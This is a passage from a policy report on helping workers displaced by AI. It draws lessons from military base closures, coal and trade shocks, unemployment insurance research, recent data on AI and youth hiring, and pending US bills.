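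A sergeant leaving with ten years' service and basic pay of $20,000 could choose between a lump sum of $30,000 (15 percent of annual pay for each year served) and $5,000 a year for 20 years (2.5 percent for each year served). At a discount rate of 5 percent, the yearly payments were worth over $60,000. The economists John Warner and Saul Pleeter found that more than 90 percent of the enlisted personnel who left on these terms, and about half of the officers, chose the lump sum. These choices saved the government $1.7 billion.

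Some of these people may have needed the money at once, to move house or pay off debts. Others may have doubted that Congress would keep paying for 20 years. Either way, a lump sum can be popular even when it leaves people with much less than a steady income would have. Most of the soldiers were also young enough to start a second career, so they needed money for the transition more than an income until old age.

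### Do longer benefits keep people out of work?

The main objection to income support is that it lengthens unemployment. Someone with a weekly benefit can afford to turn down a job or search less hard, and loses the benefit when they start work. The British miners' terms are an extreme example of this disincentive.

Extending ordinary unemployment insurance keeps people out of work longer, but the effect is fairly small. Lawrence Katz and Bruce Meyer estimated in 1990 that each extra week of available benefits lengthens unemployment by about a day. *Unemployment Insurance Extensions, Labor Market Concentration, and Match Quality*, a U.S. Census Bureau working paper released in April 2026, studies the extensions after the 2008 financial crisis. It compares workers whose benefits differed in length because of errors in measuring state unemployment rates, rather than because of differences in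 the workers or the job market, and finds that the extensions lengthened time out of work by one week.

The worker in the first section's example was unemployed for nine months. Extending her benefits from 26 to 39 weeks would pay her another $5,875, at 47 percent of her old wage. By Katz and Meyer's estimate, the 13 extra weeks of benefits would delay her return to work by about two and a half weeks. That would cost her about $1,900 in wages at her new job, much less than she would gain in benefits. But the extension would raise the share of her discounted loss that unemployment insurance covers only from 10 to 15 percent.

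Some of the delay in finding work may also be harmless. David Card, Raj Chetty and Andrea Weber compared Austrian workers who had just enough service to qualify for severance with workers who fell just short. Severance worth two months' pay reduced the rate at which people found jobs by 8 to 12 percent. Workers keep severance after starting a new job, so it does not reward them for staying unemployed. It seems to have delayed their return to work by letting them afford a longer search. Unemployment benefits probably cause delays partly for the same reason.

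Supporters of longer benefits hope that workers who search longer will find better jobs. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites studies in which longer benefits improved the match between workers and jobs, particularly for women and less educated workers. It also reports that pay and job matches got worse in North Carolina after the state cut its benefits in 2013. But the Austrian workers who searched longer did not find better jobs, and the Census Bureau paper's estimated gain in earnings could not be distinguished from chance. That estimated gain was smaller where a few employers dominated the local labor market, so workers in a mining town, for example, might search longer without finding anything better.

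The stronger argument for longer benefits is that they prevent hardship. Congress extended benefits in the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, but many people still used them up before they found work. Equitable Growth reports that their household income and spending then fell sharply unless they could get other public aid. A benefit that keeps a family in its home is useful even if the worker's next job is no better than the last.

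### Who falls outside unemployment insurance

American unemployment insurance leaves out many people who need income support. Applicants generally must have earned enough over about a year, which excludes many new graduates and part-time workers. Freelancers, gig workers and other self-employed people usually cannot claim because no employer has paid payroll tax for them. A translator who loses her work to AI could claim if she was on a company's payroll, but not if she was freelance.

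According to Equitable Growth, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found in 2022 that almost 75 percent of unemployed people who might have been eligible had not applied. Some were confused by the rules or put off by the paperwork. The figure is not specific to displaced workers, who are more likely than other unemployed people to have the steady work history that the rules favor.

A claimant's benefits depend heavily on where she lives. Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina pay benefits for a maximum of 12 weeks, while Massachusetts pays them for up to 30. Equitable Growth reports that Florida and Arizona replace less than 15 percent of average weekly wages. The worker in the example, receiving 47 percent of her old pay, would get about $5,400 over 12 weeks, less than half of what she would get over 26.

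A permanent federal program can add 13 to 20 weeks of unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment rate is high, but its triggers work so badly that it has played little part in recessions. Congress has passed temporary extensions nine times instead. Better triggers would help in a general slump, but they might not if AI eliminated jobs in one occupation while the rest of the economy kept hiring. Thousands of customer-service agents could then compete for the same few openings in a state whose unemployment rate was too low to extend their benefits.

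## Investment in regions that lost their employers

A displaced worker of 40 is too young for a bridge payment and usually needs another job. If her town has lost its main employer, there may be few good jobs to apply for. Regional investment is public spending meant to create jobs in such a place. Employment there can recover without helping the people who were laid off, though supporters of regional investment tend to assume that the new jobs will help them. Suppose a factory lays off 1,000 people, and ten years later the town has 1,000 new jobs. Total employment is back to normal, but if only 200 of those jobs went to former factory workers, the recovery has not helped the other 800.

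### What a closed base leaves behind

The longest American record of regional investment comes from closed military bases. In 1961 the Pentagon set up an Office of Economic Adjustment to help the communities around them. *A Comparison of Military Base Closures* (Rowley and Stenberg, 1993) reports that the office helped only communities that asked, and that each had to write its own plan for reusing the base. Other agencies contributed money and advice, for example on turning a military runway into a city airport.

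When a military base closes, the government can give the land to the town because it owns the site. GAO's *Military Base Closures* (2005) explains that communities could get surplus land for schools, parks or airports at little or no cost, and could also apply for land on which to create jobs. The Pentagon had expected to raise about $4.7 billion by selling land from the four rounds of closures between 1988 and 1995, but it raised about $595 million, mainly because national policy had shifted toward helping the towns. The owner of a closed factory has no duty to help the town, and can sell the building to anyone or leave it empty.

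The land's value depended on its buildings and location. Bangor, Maine, lay on the air route between the United States and Europe and built a successful commercial airport on its old base. Roswell, New Mexico, used the military housing to attract retirees. Glasgow, Montana, leased part of its base to a small religious college, which later closed. By 1990 the Glasgow site had 24 civilian jobs, down from 309 before the base closed.

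Reusing closed bases also took time. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures Since 1988* attributes delays to disputes over who should get the property, unrealistic federal valuations and buildings that did not meet local codes. Contamination caused the longest delays. At some bases, Foreign Policy In Focus reports, environmental and business groups agreed to separate clean parcels from polluted ones so that building could start on the clean land.

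Another advantage for base towns was that the Office of Economic Adjustment required them to bring together the officials who retrained workers and the officials who recruited employers. Powers and Markusen point out that nobody required this for people laid off by defense contractors.

### Did the towns recover?

Jobs returned to the bases slowly. GAO's *Military Bases* reported in 1996 that new employers on 60 bases had replaced about 21 percent of 88,000 civilian Defense Department jobs. GAO's 2002 report put the figure for all four rounds of base closures at 62 percent. By October 2003 it was 72 percent, or 92,921 of 129,649 jobs.

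Results varied enormously from one base to another, as GAO's figures for 2003 show.

| Base | Civilian jobs lost | Jobs created on the site | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glenview Naval Air Station, Illinois | 389 | 3,262 | 839% |
| Castle Air Force Base, California | 1,149 | 2,183 | 190% |
| Fort Devens, Massachusetts | 2,178 | 2,288 | 105% |
| Alameda naval air station and depot, California | 3,228 | 2,228 | 69% |
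| Charleston Naval Complex, South Carolina | 6,272 | 3,339 | 53% |
| Fort Ritchie, Maryland | 1,373 | 52 | 4% |

These figures cover only the old base. Castle's new tenants created almost twice as many jobs as the Air Force had cut, yet unemployment in surrounding Merced County was 15.8 percent in 2004, the highest of the 62 communities GAO studied.

The figures also leave out soldiers, whose spending had supported other local jobs. Rowley and Stenberg examined 83 counties where bases had closed since the 1960s. By 1990, new employers had added 162,185 jobs on those bases, nearly twice the 86,967 civilian jobs lost. But the military had also moved 132,376 of its personnel away, so the new jobs replaced only 74 percent of the combined civilian and military total. A third of the counties had not regained even the number of civilian jobs they had lost.

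When a base closed, rural counties lost nearly 10 percent of their jobs on average, compared with less than 4 percent in metropolitan counties. From 1969 to 1988, employment in rural counties where a base closed grew at only 78 percent of the average rate for rural counties.

Most base towns looked healthy on broader measures. GAO found that 69 percent of the 62 communities it examined had unemployment at or below the national rate in 2004. But many had also been healthy before the closures. *Economic Renewal*, a 1999 Pentagon report, says that 60 percent of 62 communities met the same standard in 1988.

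Studies with comparison groups give a better idea of what the closures did. *The Effects of Military Base Closures on Local Communities* (Dardia, McCarthy and colleagues, 1996) compared three California communities with similar ones that had kept their bases. The effects were noticeable but local, and milder than predicted. *Measuring the Economic Effects of Military Base Closures* (Hooker and Knetter, 2001) studied closures across the country between 1971 and 1994. For each job that left with the base, the county usually lost less than one job in total, and income per person hardly changed. A likely reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* (2011), is that many bases bought supplies elsewhere and their personnel shopped on base.

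A later study, *The Local Economic Impacts of Military Personnel* (Zou 2018), found more damage, with cuts between 1988 and 2000 eliminating about 1.2 nearby civilian jobs for each soldier who left. This estimate deserves more weight on this point because Zou tries to correct for the military not choosing at random where to cut. But Zou also found little change in local wages. Fewer people moved in and rents fell, so the affected areas became smaller without becoming much poorer on average.

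The American withdrawal from Germany is an even cleaner test because local officials had no warning and no say. About 200,000 soldiers left within roughly five years of the end of the Cold War. *Foreign Troops, Local Economies* (Kochems and Schmidhäuser, 2026) estimates that full-time employment in the affected towns was 7.1 percent lower over the next ten years than it would have been without the withdrawal. Only the larger towns eventually returned to their earlier employment levels.

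### What each new job cost

GAO reports that federal agencies spent about $1.9 billion on redevelopment aid for the four rounds of closures, or about $20,400 for each of the 92,921 jobs on the old bases. That figure could be too high, because the $1.9 billion includes some help for individual workers. It could also be far too low, because it assumes that the aid created every job on the bases. If employers would have created half of those jobs nearby anyway, the cost per additional job doubles to about $40,900.

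It also leaves out the land and $8.3 billion of environmental cleanup. With the cleanup, the cost would be about $110,000 per job, but the Pentagon might have had to do some of that work even if the bases had stayed open.

Kochems and Schmidhäuser calculate that keeping American troops in Germany took $110,400 of military spending for each local job. They cite an estimate of at most $19,000 per job for subsidies aimed at the country's weak regions. The comparison is a good argument against keeping a base open for the sake of local employment, though it is a poor way to judge the deployment itself, because the troops were there to defend West Germany.

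None of these figures measures the cost per displaced worker hired. If one in five of the jobs on the American bases went to workers displaced by the closures, the government spent about $102,000 for each displaced worker hired. The worker in the first section's example lost about $115,000 in discounted earnings, so the same money could have compensated her almost in full. The other four people hired and the town also gained something. But a program that aims to help displaced workers should count how many of them it employs, and the American audits did not include that count.

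### What happened to the base workers

The federal government guaranteed each career civil servant at a closing base another federal post or a new job offer, rather than relying on new employers to hire them. This helps explain why closures in the 1960s had little effect on unemployment. Many of the workers moved away, as did soldiers' families, leaving jobs that other residents could take. Low unemployment in a base town was therefore partly a result of people leaving.

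The German civilians who worked at American bases had no comparable guarantee when the US Army left. Kochems and Schmidhäuser followed 11,210 people who had worked at the same base for at least four years and were 25 to 50 years old just before the layoff. They matched each with a similar worker from an area without a troop withdrawal. In the year of the layoff, the base workers were 50 percentage points less likely to have a job than their matches. Fifteen years later they were still about 20 points less likely, and their daily wages were 9.2 percent lower.

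The employment gap probably exaggerates the damage, though the lower wages are harder to dismiss. After fifteen years the gap consisted entirely of people missing from the social security records, and some of them had become self-employed, joined the civil service or left the country. Sixteen percent of the base workers were foreign citizens, twice the share in the comparison group, so emigration may explain a good deal of the gap.

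Most of the base workers who found jobs found them in a different municipality, so even in a town that eventually recovered, many of the new jobs must have gone to other people. A stronger local economy still seems to have helped, since workers from regions with weak labor markets lost more. The study has no separate results for workers from the towns that recovered.

### Casinos and submarines

In New London County, Connecticut, new jobs came quickly. As the submarine builder Electric Boat cut its workforce, local officials promoted tourism and an Indian tribe opened a casino. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1992 that the casino had hired up to 3,300 people, many of them laid off from defense work.

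But these were mostly lower-paid jobs that made no use of shipyard skills. Powers and Markusen think the county should have done more to attract manufacturers and prepare shipyard workers for modern factory jobs. Those jobs seem a better match for the workers' skills, and the retraining project described earlier did find Connecticut manufacturers who were short of skilled workers. But manufacturing in the county was shrinking, and planners could not be sure of attracting new factories. Without the casinos, some laid-off workers might have had no job at all.

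Two decades later, the casinos were laying people off, while the Navy was ordering more submarines and the shipyard was hiring. Marketplace's *why casino workers are training build submarines* (2016) quotes an Electric Boat engineer complaining that applicants lacked basic manufacturing skills, such as math and using tools. The area had to set up a new training course. By 2026, according to *The seaside town trying to reclaim its title as Submarine Capital*, 8,000 new jobs were possible in a single year.

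Employment in Groton, the "Submarine Capital," has recovered strongly, but the recovery came too late for some of the workers who had lost their jobs. A machinist laid off at 45 in 1992 was 69 when Marketplace reported on the labor shortage in 2016.

### Coal regions

Coal regions usually have less to offer an employer than a base town with a runway, and their governments have tried to make up for this with money. Since 2015 the Appalachian Regional Commission, a partnership of federal and state governments, has awarded POWER grants to places hurt by the decline of coal. The grants pay for things like business sites, internet connections and training. The commission publishes the number of jobs that grant recipients expect to create or keep, but these counts have no comparison group and do not show how many of the jobs went to former coal workers. The losses that Colmer and colleagues measured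 among American coal workers continued through 2019, so the grants did not prevent them. Whether the losses would have been larger without the grants is unknown.

The Ruhr shows how much the type of investment matters. In 1962 the carmaker Opel opened a plant in Bochum on the site of a closed mine. The plant needed many manual workers while other mines nearby were closing, so miners could change jobs without moving away. A university opened in the city three years later. It helped the region a great deal in the long run, but it did more for miners' children than for miners. By the time Opel closed the plant in 2014, most of the miners it could have helped had retired.

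Germany is now spending on a much larger scale. A 2020 law provides up to €40 billion by 2038 for regions that mine lignite, partly for federal projects such as railways and research institutes and partly for projects the states choose. That is eight times the maximum the government plans to spend on bridge payments for coal workers, though the fund is meant for whole regions and not only for miners. It is too early to know what the money will achieve. It helps that much of it can arrive before the last mines close, but the research institutes will mostly hire scientists, most of them from outside the region.

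### Jobs came back, but to other people

The clearest evidence that places and people can recover separately comes from American areas that lost factories to Chinese competition. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used employment records to follow areas and their workers from 2000 to 2019, comparing areas whose industries faced a large rise in Chinese imports with less exposed areas.

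The exposed areas did not get their manufacturing jobs back, but after 2010 they added enough jobs in other industries to more than make up the loss by 2019. Most of the growth was in restaurants and hotels, shops, health care and schools, which generally pay similar workers less than other industries do. Women, college graduates, immigrants and members of ethnic minorities took a large share of the new jobs.

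Few of the new jobs went to former factory workers. The study's estimates can be applied to an area with 100,000 working-age residents, 15,000 of whom had manufacturing jobs in 2000. If the area was more exposed than average by a typical amount (one standard deviation), it would have gained about 3,500 more jobs outside manufacturing than an area with average exposure. At most about 370 more of its former manufacturing workers would have moved into such jobs locally.

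By 2019, those workers were nearly as likely to have a job as manufacturing workers from less exposed areas. Those who had started on the highest pay had almost caught up, but those who had started on low or middling pay were less likely to be working and much less likely to have moved up to a well-paid job. Many who had worked in high-paying industries were now in low-paying ones.

The study casts doubt on the assumption that once a town has enough jobs again, its former factory workers will have them. It does not evaluate any investment program, however. Such programs probably had little to do with most of the growth, and a well-designed one might have reached more of the displaced workers.

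One reason displaced workers did not benefit from the recovery is that it took more than ten years. A worker who was 50 when imports surged was over 60 by the time new jobs became plentiful, and by then she had probably retired or taken a worse job. The government was also slow to redevelop its bases. In 1999, six years after it decided to close the base at Alameda, the site had 1,364 jobs, about 42 percent of the number lost.

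The kind of work new employers offer also matters. Hospitals and schools often require a degree or a license, while shops and restaurants will hire a former machinist but pay much less. The new jobs at Alameda were also a poor match for the old ones, since mechanics had overhauled aircraft there and the new tenants included film studios.

Newcomers are often better placed than displaced workers to take the new jobs. Someone leaving school or arriving from abroad has no old wage to compare with a starting salary, and can choose a course or a town to suit the vacancies. Displaced workers tended to stay where they were. Autor and colleagues found that factory workers in exposed areas became less likely to take a job in another area, perhaps partly because falling house prices made it cheaper to stay.

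Autor and colleagues suggest that the former workers may have helped create jobs for the newcomers. As the former workers aged, Social Security and Medicare brought federal money into the area, much of it for health care. Younger people moved in to provide that care, and their children needed teachers. The economists say this possible explanation still needs testing, but it fits the industries that grew.

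### When new jobs reach the displaced

In the cases where displaced workers benefited (the Opel plant, the Connecticut casino and the Pentagon's guarantee to its civil servants), jobs became available at about the time of the layoffs. The Opel plant and the guarantee also offered work that suited people's experience. No one has compared enough programs to show how much each factor matters, but a training center or research park that opens eight years after a mine closes is unlikely to help the miners much. Governments could also attach conditions to the money, such as requiring subsidized employers to interview displaced workers first. Otherwise employers have good reason to hire the youngest and best-qualified applicants, wherever they come from.

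Regional investment also makes sense only where job losses are concentrated. Rowley and Stenberg cite a 1970 study, which found that a base closure reduced a community's total employment when the jobs cut equaled at least 5 percent of its population. Smaller closures had no consistent effect. A town of 20,000 people would reach the 5 percent threshold if AI replaced 1,000 workers at a local call center, while a metropolitan area of 2 million would have to lose 100,000 jobs.

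AI will probably produce some towns like that, since companies have often put call centers and claims-processing offices in small cities where wages are low. But most of the work that AI can do is more spread out than mining or shipbuilding. Every county has bookkeepers, clerks and customer-service staff, and many of the best-paid jobs exposed to AI are in large cities with a wide range of employers, the kind of place that recovered best from base closures. If an accountant in Chicago loses her job to AI, her main problem is likely to be that accounting firms everywhere want fewer accountants, which a new business park would not change.

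Regional investment could help young people who would have taken the lost jobs, whom programs for displaced workers cannot help. Autor and colleagues found that factory employment fell mostly because fewer young people, mainly white men without college degrees, entered it, not because older workers left. AI may similarly shut out graduates in towns where one large office used to hire them every year. A new employer could hire these graduates even if it arrived too late for the people who had worked at that office.

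## How job loss from AI differs from the earlier cases

Using the experience of defense, trade and coal workers to judge aid for workers displaced by AI relies on an argument in three steps:

1. Retraining, wage insurance, bridge payments and other forms of help had certain effects on those earlier workers.
2. Workers displaced by AI resemble them in the ways that produced those effects.
3. The same help would therefore have similar effects on workers displaced by AI.

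The second step is the weakest, and it can hold for compensation but not for retraining. Compensation replaces lost pay whatever caused the layoff, but a nursing course raises a worker's pay only if hospitals are hiring when she finishes.

### What employers have done so far

Up to late 2026, employers seem to have responded to AI mainly by hiring fewer young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) ranks occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI and uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at the firms in these records rose by about 6 percent overall, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

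Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. This left their employment in the exposed occupations 19 percent below where it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others, compared with a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Layoffs do not explain the shortfall, because young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and that likelihood fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as elsewhere.

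Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post from the French central bank. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent-contract hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the gap shrinks with age. Total employment at firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

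Young French workers also left permanent jobs less often, with departures falling by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and by 6 percent in the least exposed. Fewer departures leave fewer posts to fill, so AI may not be the direct cause of all the lost hiring. But workers may also be staying because other employers are hiring less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that they cannot fully separate the two explanations in their data either.

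Evidence from Canada gives less support for blaming AI. Statistics Canada, the national statistics agency, found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, November 2026). In an earlier study for the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment had generally grown whether or not jobs were exposed to AI, but they could not separate AI's effects from those of the pandemic, population changes and trade tensions with the United States. Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, find that the weakness in the youth job market is concentrated among teenagers, few of whom compete for junior office jobs. Still, the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding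 work since 2019, relative to others, although workers in those occupations have left or lost jobs at about the same rate as other workers.

The American figures have weaknesses too. Young people's employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The gap shrinks to 9 points after adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, or AI may affect graduates most because they do the work it is good at. Young people's employment in exposed and less exposed jobs had also diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the study, call the AI diagnosis flawed.

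Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The declines were also larger where people used AI to do tasks for them than where they used it as an assistant. AI is therefore probably one cause of the American decline, but no one has established how much of the decline it caused.

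### Jobs that no one was offered

An employer can shrink its workforce without laying anyone off. Suppose an occupation employs a million people and 15 percent leave each year, so employers normally hire 150,000 replacements. If AI lets them manage with 10 percent fewer staff by the end of the year, they can hire only 50,000 people, eliminating two-thirds of the usual openings, and lay off no one. Autor and colleagues found that Chinese imports shrank American factory employment in much the same way.

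Severance, wage insurance and bridge payments all depend on having had a job, so they do not help graduates who have never been hired. Their losses can still be serious, and *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* cites studies showing that people who enter the job market during a recession can earn less for years.

Training costs such a graduate less than it costs a displaced worker, because she has no wage to give up and has about forty years to benefit. But she has often just finished a degree, and she lacks experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach than knowledge they acquire through practice. If so, another classroom course may teach her more of what AI can already do. An apprenticeship or a subsidized first job would be more useful, though employers that have stopped hiring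 juniors would probably need a large subsidy to take her.

### Will layoffs follow?

Those who expect little displacement say that AI can create work as well as replace it. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a French Treasury paper, explains that AI may take over some workers' tasks but also make workers more productive, which can increase demand for them. In earlier technological revolutions, new jobs made up for those lost. SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026), by an American technology policy group, argues that AI can mostly assist workers instead of displacing them if firms and governments make the right choices now.

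Those who expect AI to displace many workers see the hiring slowdown as the first stage. Minutes from a committee of France's Assemblée nationale record the argument that a company naturally begins by limiting recruitment while a technology is immature. A larger shock could follow if AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, work as well as promised. The minutes cite a Goldman Sachs estimate, made before such agents appeared, that AI could automate 17 to 30 percent of human work. The American Enterprise Institute's *De-Skilling the Knowledge Economy* (2025) warns that many mid-level workers in finance, government and health care could lose their jobs.

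Much of the disagreement is about how much more customers would buy if AI made services cheaper. If AI lets each accountant serve 25 percent more clients, firms will need as many accountants as before only if they attract 25 percent more work. In a survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that the firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

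History gives reason for optimism about the total number of jobs, but less about the prospects of displaced workers, because the new jobs can go mostly to other people, as they did in the areas hit by Chinese imports.

The payroll data cannot settle the dispute, because they reflect employers' use of AI only up to mid-2026 and AI is still improving quickly. If the pessimists are right, experienced workers in exposed occupations should start losing their jobs more often. The ADP data show no such increase, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college graduates in California. DG Trésor reports that the first layoffs companies attributed to AI were concentrated in finance and computing, but that AI was sometimes a pretext.

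### If AI displaced eight million people

The number of people displaced matters because some kinds of help work only for a limited number at a time. As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose AI displaced 8 million American workers in three years. The table compares this displacement with the loss of private defense jobs, using the size of the workforce at each time, the 200,000 training vouchers the main federal program now provides each year, and TAA's average spending of $36,000 per trainee.

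| | Defense, 1987–1996 | AI illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost | 1.4 million | 8 million |
| Jobs lost per year | 155,000 | 2.7 million |
| Share of all workers per year | 0.13% | 1.8% |
| Training vouchers per 100 displaced workers | 129 | 7.5 |
| Yearly cost of TAA-style aid for all | $5.6 billion | $96 billion |

AI would displace about 17 times as many workers a year as the defense drawdown did, or 14 times as many after adjusting for the growth of the workforce. Today's vouchers could have covered every displaced defense worker, but even if no one else used them, they would cover only about one in thirteen of the workers displaced by AI.

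More money could fund more training vouchers, but colleges would also need teachers and classrooms, and graduates would need jobs. Among recent federal trainees whose new occupation was recorded, 16 percent became heavy-truck drivers. If a million displaced workers retrained each year and entered occupations in the same proportions, 160,000 of them would become heavy-truck drivers. They would compete for work with one another and with existing drivers, which could lower pay for all of them.

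Job openings would be less scarce than the comparison with defense suggests, at least at first. The illustration implies about 222,000 displaced workers a month, while 3.2 million Americans quit their jobs in June 2026. If employers refilled every one of those jobs, there would be about 14 openings for each worker displaced by AI. If the displaced workers looked only in the most exposed quarter of the job market, and a quarter of the quits happened there, they would have 3.6 openings each, or 1.8 if employers left half of those jobs unfilled. They would also be competing for those jobs with graduates, people who had quit and workers displaced for other reasons.

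Job-search help is less effective when vacancies are scarce, because a person who finds a job more often takes one that another job seeker would have gotten. Wage insurance also reaches fewer people if fewer find work. Longer unemployment benefits become more important, since people can receive them without finding a job.

An economy can recover even when a large number of workers are displaced. *After the Cold War* (1992), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, reports that 12.4 million people left defense industry jobs after the Second World War and another 10.6 million left the armed forces. The economy absorbed them with little difficulty. Consumers had wartime savings to spend on purchases they had postponed for years, and factories needed workers to make those goods. The government had also been planning for the change since 1943. Strong demand would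 help workers displaced by AI too, but it would help less if employers could meet it by using more AI instead of hiring more staff.

### How much warning workers get

Defense cuts were visible years in advance because Congress had to approve the budgets. In early 1992, the Office of Technology Assessment published projections of defense employment for 2001. The Ruhr miners had eleven years' notice. No public body sets a schedule for adopting AI, and a company may not know a year ahead which jobs it will cut.

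The technology is also hard to predict. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite figures showing that AI's score on software engineering tests rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. Someone who began a two-year programming course in 2023 chose it when AI could do very little of the work. The American Enterprise Institute recommends better forecasting and larger training accounts for workers. Better forecasts would help, but using a forecast several years old to decide who gets aid would be risky.

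Short notice weakens every form of help that needs preparation, such as retraining workers before a layoff, negotiating a gradual closure or attracting a new employer to a town. It strengthens the case for aid that is in place before layoffs begin and expands through a preset trigger rather than a new law.

Another reason firm conversion would be less useful is that a company that replaces staff with AI doesn't need a new product. Defense contractors had lost their main customer and needed something else to sell, while a company using AI may be selling more than ever. It could still move people to other work, as AM General did. It may also be able to compensate displaced workers out of what it saves, as the Pacific coast shipping companies did.

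A hiring slowdown can be a warning of layoffs. A 45-year-old bookkeeper who notices that her firm has stopped hiring junior staff could start a course while she still has her job. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that studying while working full-time costs far less than staying out of work to study. But most American aid starts only after a layoff, so she would usually have to pay for the course herself.

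### Where displaced workers could go

When the Pentagon bought fewer submarines, a shipyard electrician's skills were still valuable on a building site. If AI can do most of a translator's work, it can do so for every employer. Job-search help and moving allowances mainly help people find similar work elsewhere, so they would be less useful to her than they were to many defense workers. She would have a stronger reason to train for a different occupation, provided AI does not soon reduce demand for that one too.

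Some occupations still seem fairly safe choices. In the ADP data, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew in about 60 percent of the occupations in the fifth least exposed to AI, compared with about 30 percent of those in the most exposed fifth. Hyman and his co-authors also found larger gains for trainees who aimed for less exposed work. But both results come from a period when AI had displaced few people. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* gives the example of child care, which has little exposure to AI. If many displaced clerks moved into it, the work could become less secure for everyone in it.

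Wage insurance could make such a move easier to afford. But if AI permanently lowered the value of a worker's old skills, two years of payments would cover even less of her loss than they would for someone whose pay gradually recovered.

### Savings, skills and age

Exposed workers differ greatly in how well they could cope with losing a job. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* scores each occupation on this, giving equal weight to workers' savings, how easily their skills transfer to other jobs, the density of the job markets where they live, and the share aged 55 or over. In the January 2026 version, 37.1 million workers are in the most exposed quarter, and 26.5 million of them are in occupations with above-average scores. Another 6.1 million are in occupations with high exposure and very low scores, up from 3.3 million in the count mentioned earlier, so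 that figure is only a rough guide.

Marketing managers and web designers are among the workers best placed to adapt if AI displaces them, while secretaries, office clerks and receptionists are among the worst placed. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that 86 percent of the vulnerable workers are women. These workers make up between 3.1 and 5.2 percent of the workforce in 90 percent of the urban areas studied, so they are too evenly spread for regional investment to reach most of them.

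Workers with few savings need income support more urgently than a well-paid engineer did. The paper cites a study of older people who lost their jobs, which found lasting symptoms of depression among those with below-median wealth. Savings also let people search longer for work, but as with Austrian severance pay, the extra time may not lead to a better-paid job.

The high scores of many professionals would overstate their prospects if AI also disrupted the occupations that match their skills. The paper measures how similar an occupation's skills are to those of every other occupation, giving more weight to occupations with many jobs and good growth prospects, but it does not reduce the weight of those that AI might disrupt. Suppose a worker's skills are a 90 percent match for a group of occupations with 80 jobs and a 30 percent match for another with 20. Her average match is 78 percent,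 but if AI stops the first group from hiring, only the 30 percent match is left. The paper acknowledges that its scores might not hold if AI made whole sets of skills redundant.

Earlier displacements are an uncertain guide to how professionals displaced by AI would fare. In New England, defense workers with degrees typically lost less of their hourly pay than those without. But the paper cites one study in which displaced workers with bachelor's degrees lost 20 percent of their wages, while high school dropouts lost 3 percent. It cites another in which education reduced the losses. Wage insurance would also exclude many professionals if it kept TAA's old limit on how much the new job could pay.

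The earlier evidence is more relevant if layoffs do reach experienced staff, who tend to be older. A study that the paper cites found that displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find work again than those aged 35 to 44. A 62-year-old secretary displaced by AI may have as little chance of a new career as a coal miner of the same age, so a bridge payment could suit her just as well.

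But far more people might need a bridge payment. Germany had about 32,000 hard-coal miners when it agreed to close its mines. If AI displaced, at age 60, one in ten of the 6.1 million vulnerable American workers, and each received the $130,000 calculated earlier for someone who had earned $50,000, the total cost would be about $79 billion.

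## Current plans for workers displaced by AI

In late 2026, the main American plans for workers displaced by AI are three bills in Congress, all from Democrats, and proposals from an AI company and several research groups. Senator Ron Wyden's bill would strengthen unemployment insurance. Senator Mark Kelly's would tax technology companies to pay for a workers' fund, and Representative Greg Casar's would tax AI use to pay for public jobs. None has become law, and any that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

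### Three bills in Congress

Senator Wyden's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would help people who lose their jobs for any reason. Every state would have to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, paying at least 75 percent of a worker's average weekly pay in her best recent quarter. States could cap the weekly benefit, but at no less than two-thirds of the state's average wage. They would have until January 2028 to comply. If her state's average wage was at least $1,082 a week, a worker who had earned $50,000 a year would get about $721 a week, compared with $452 at the 47 percent rate used in the earlier examples.

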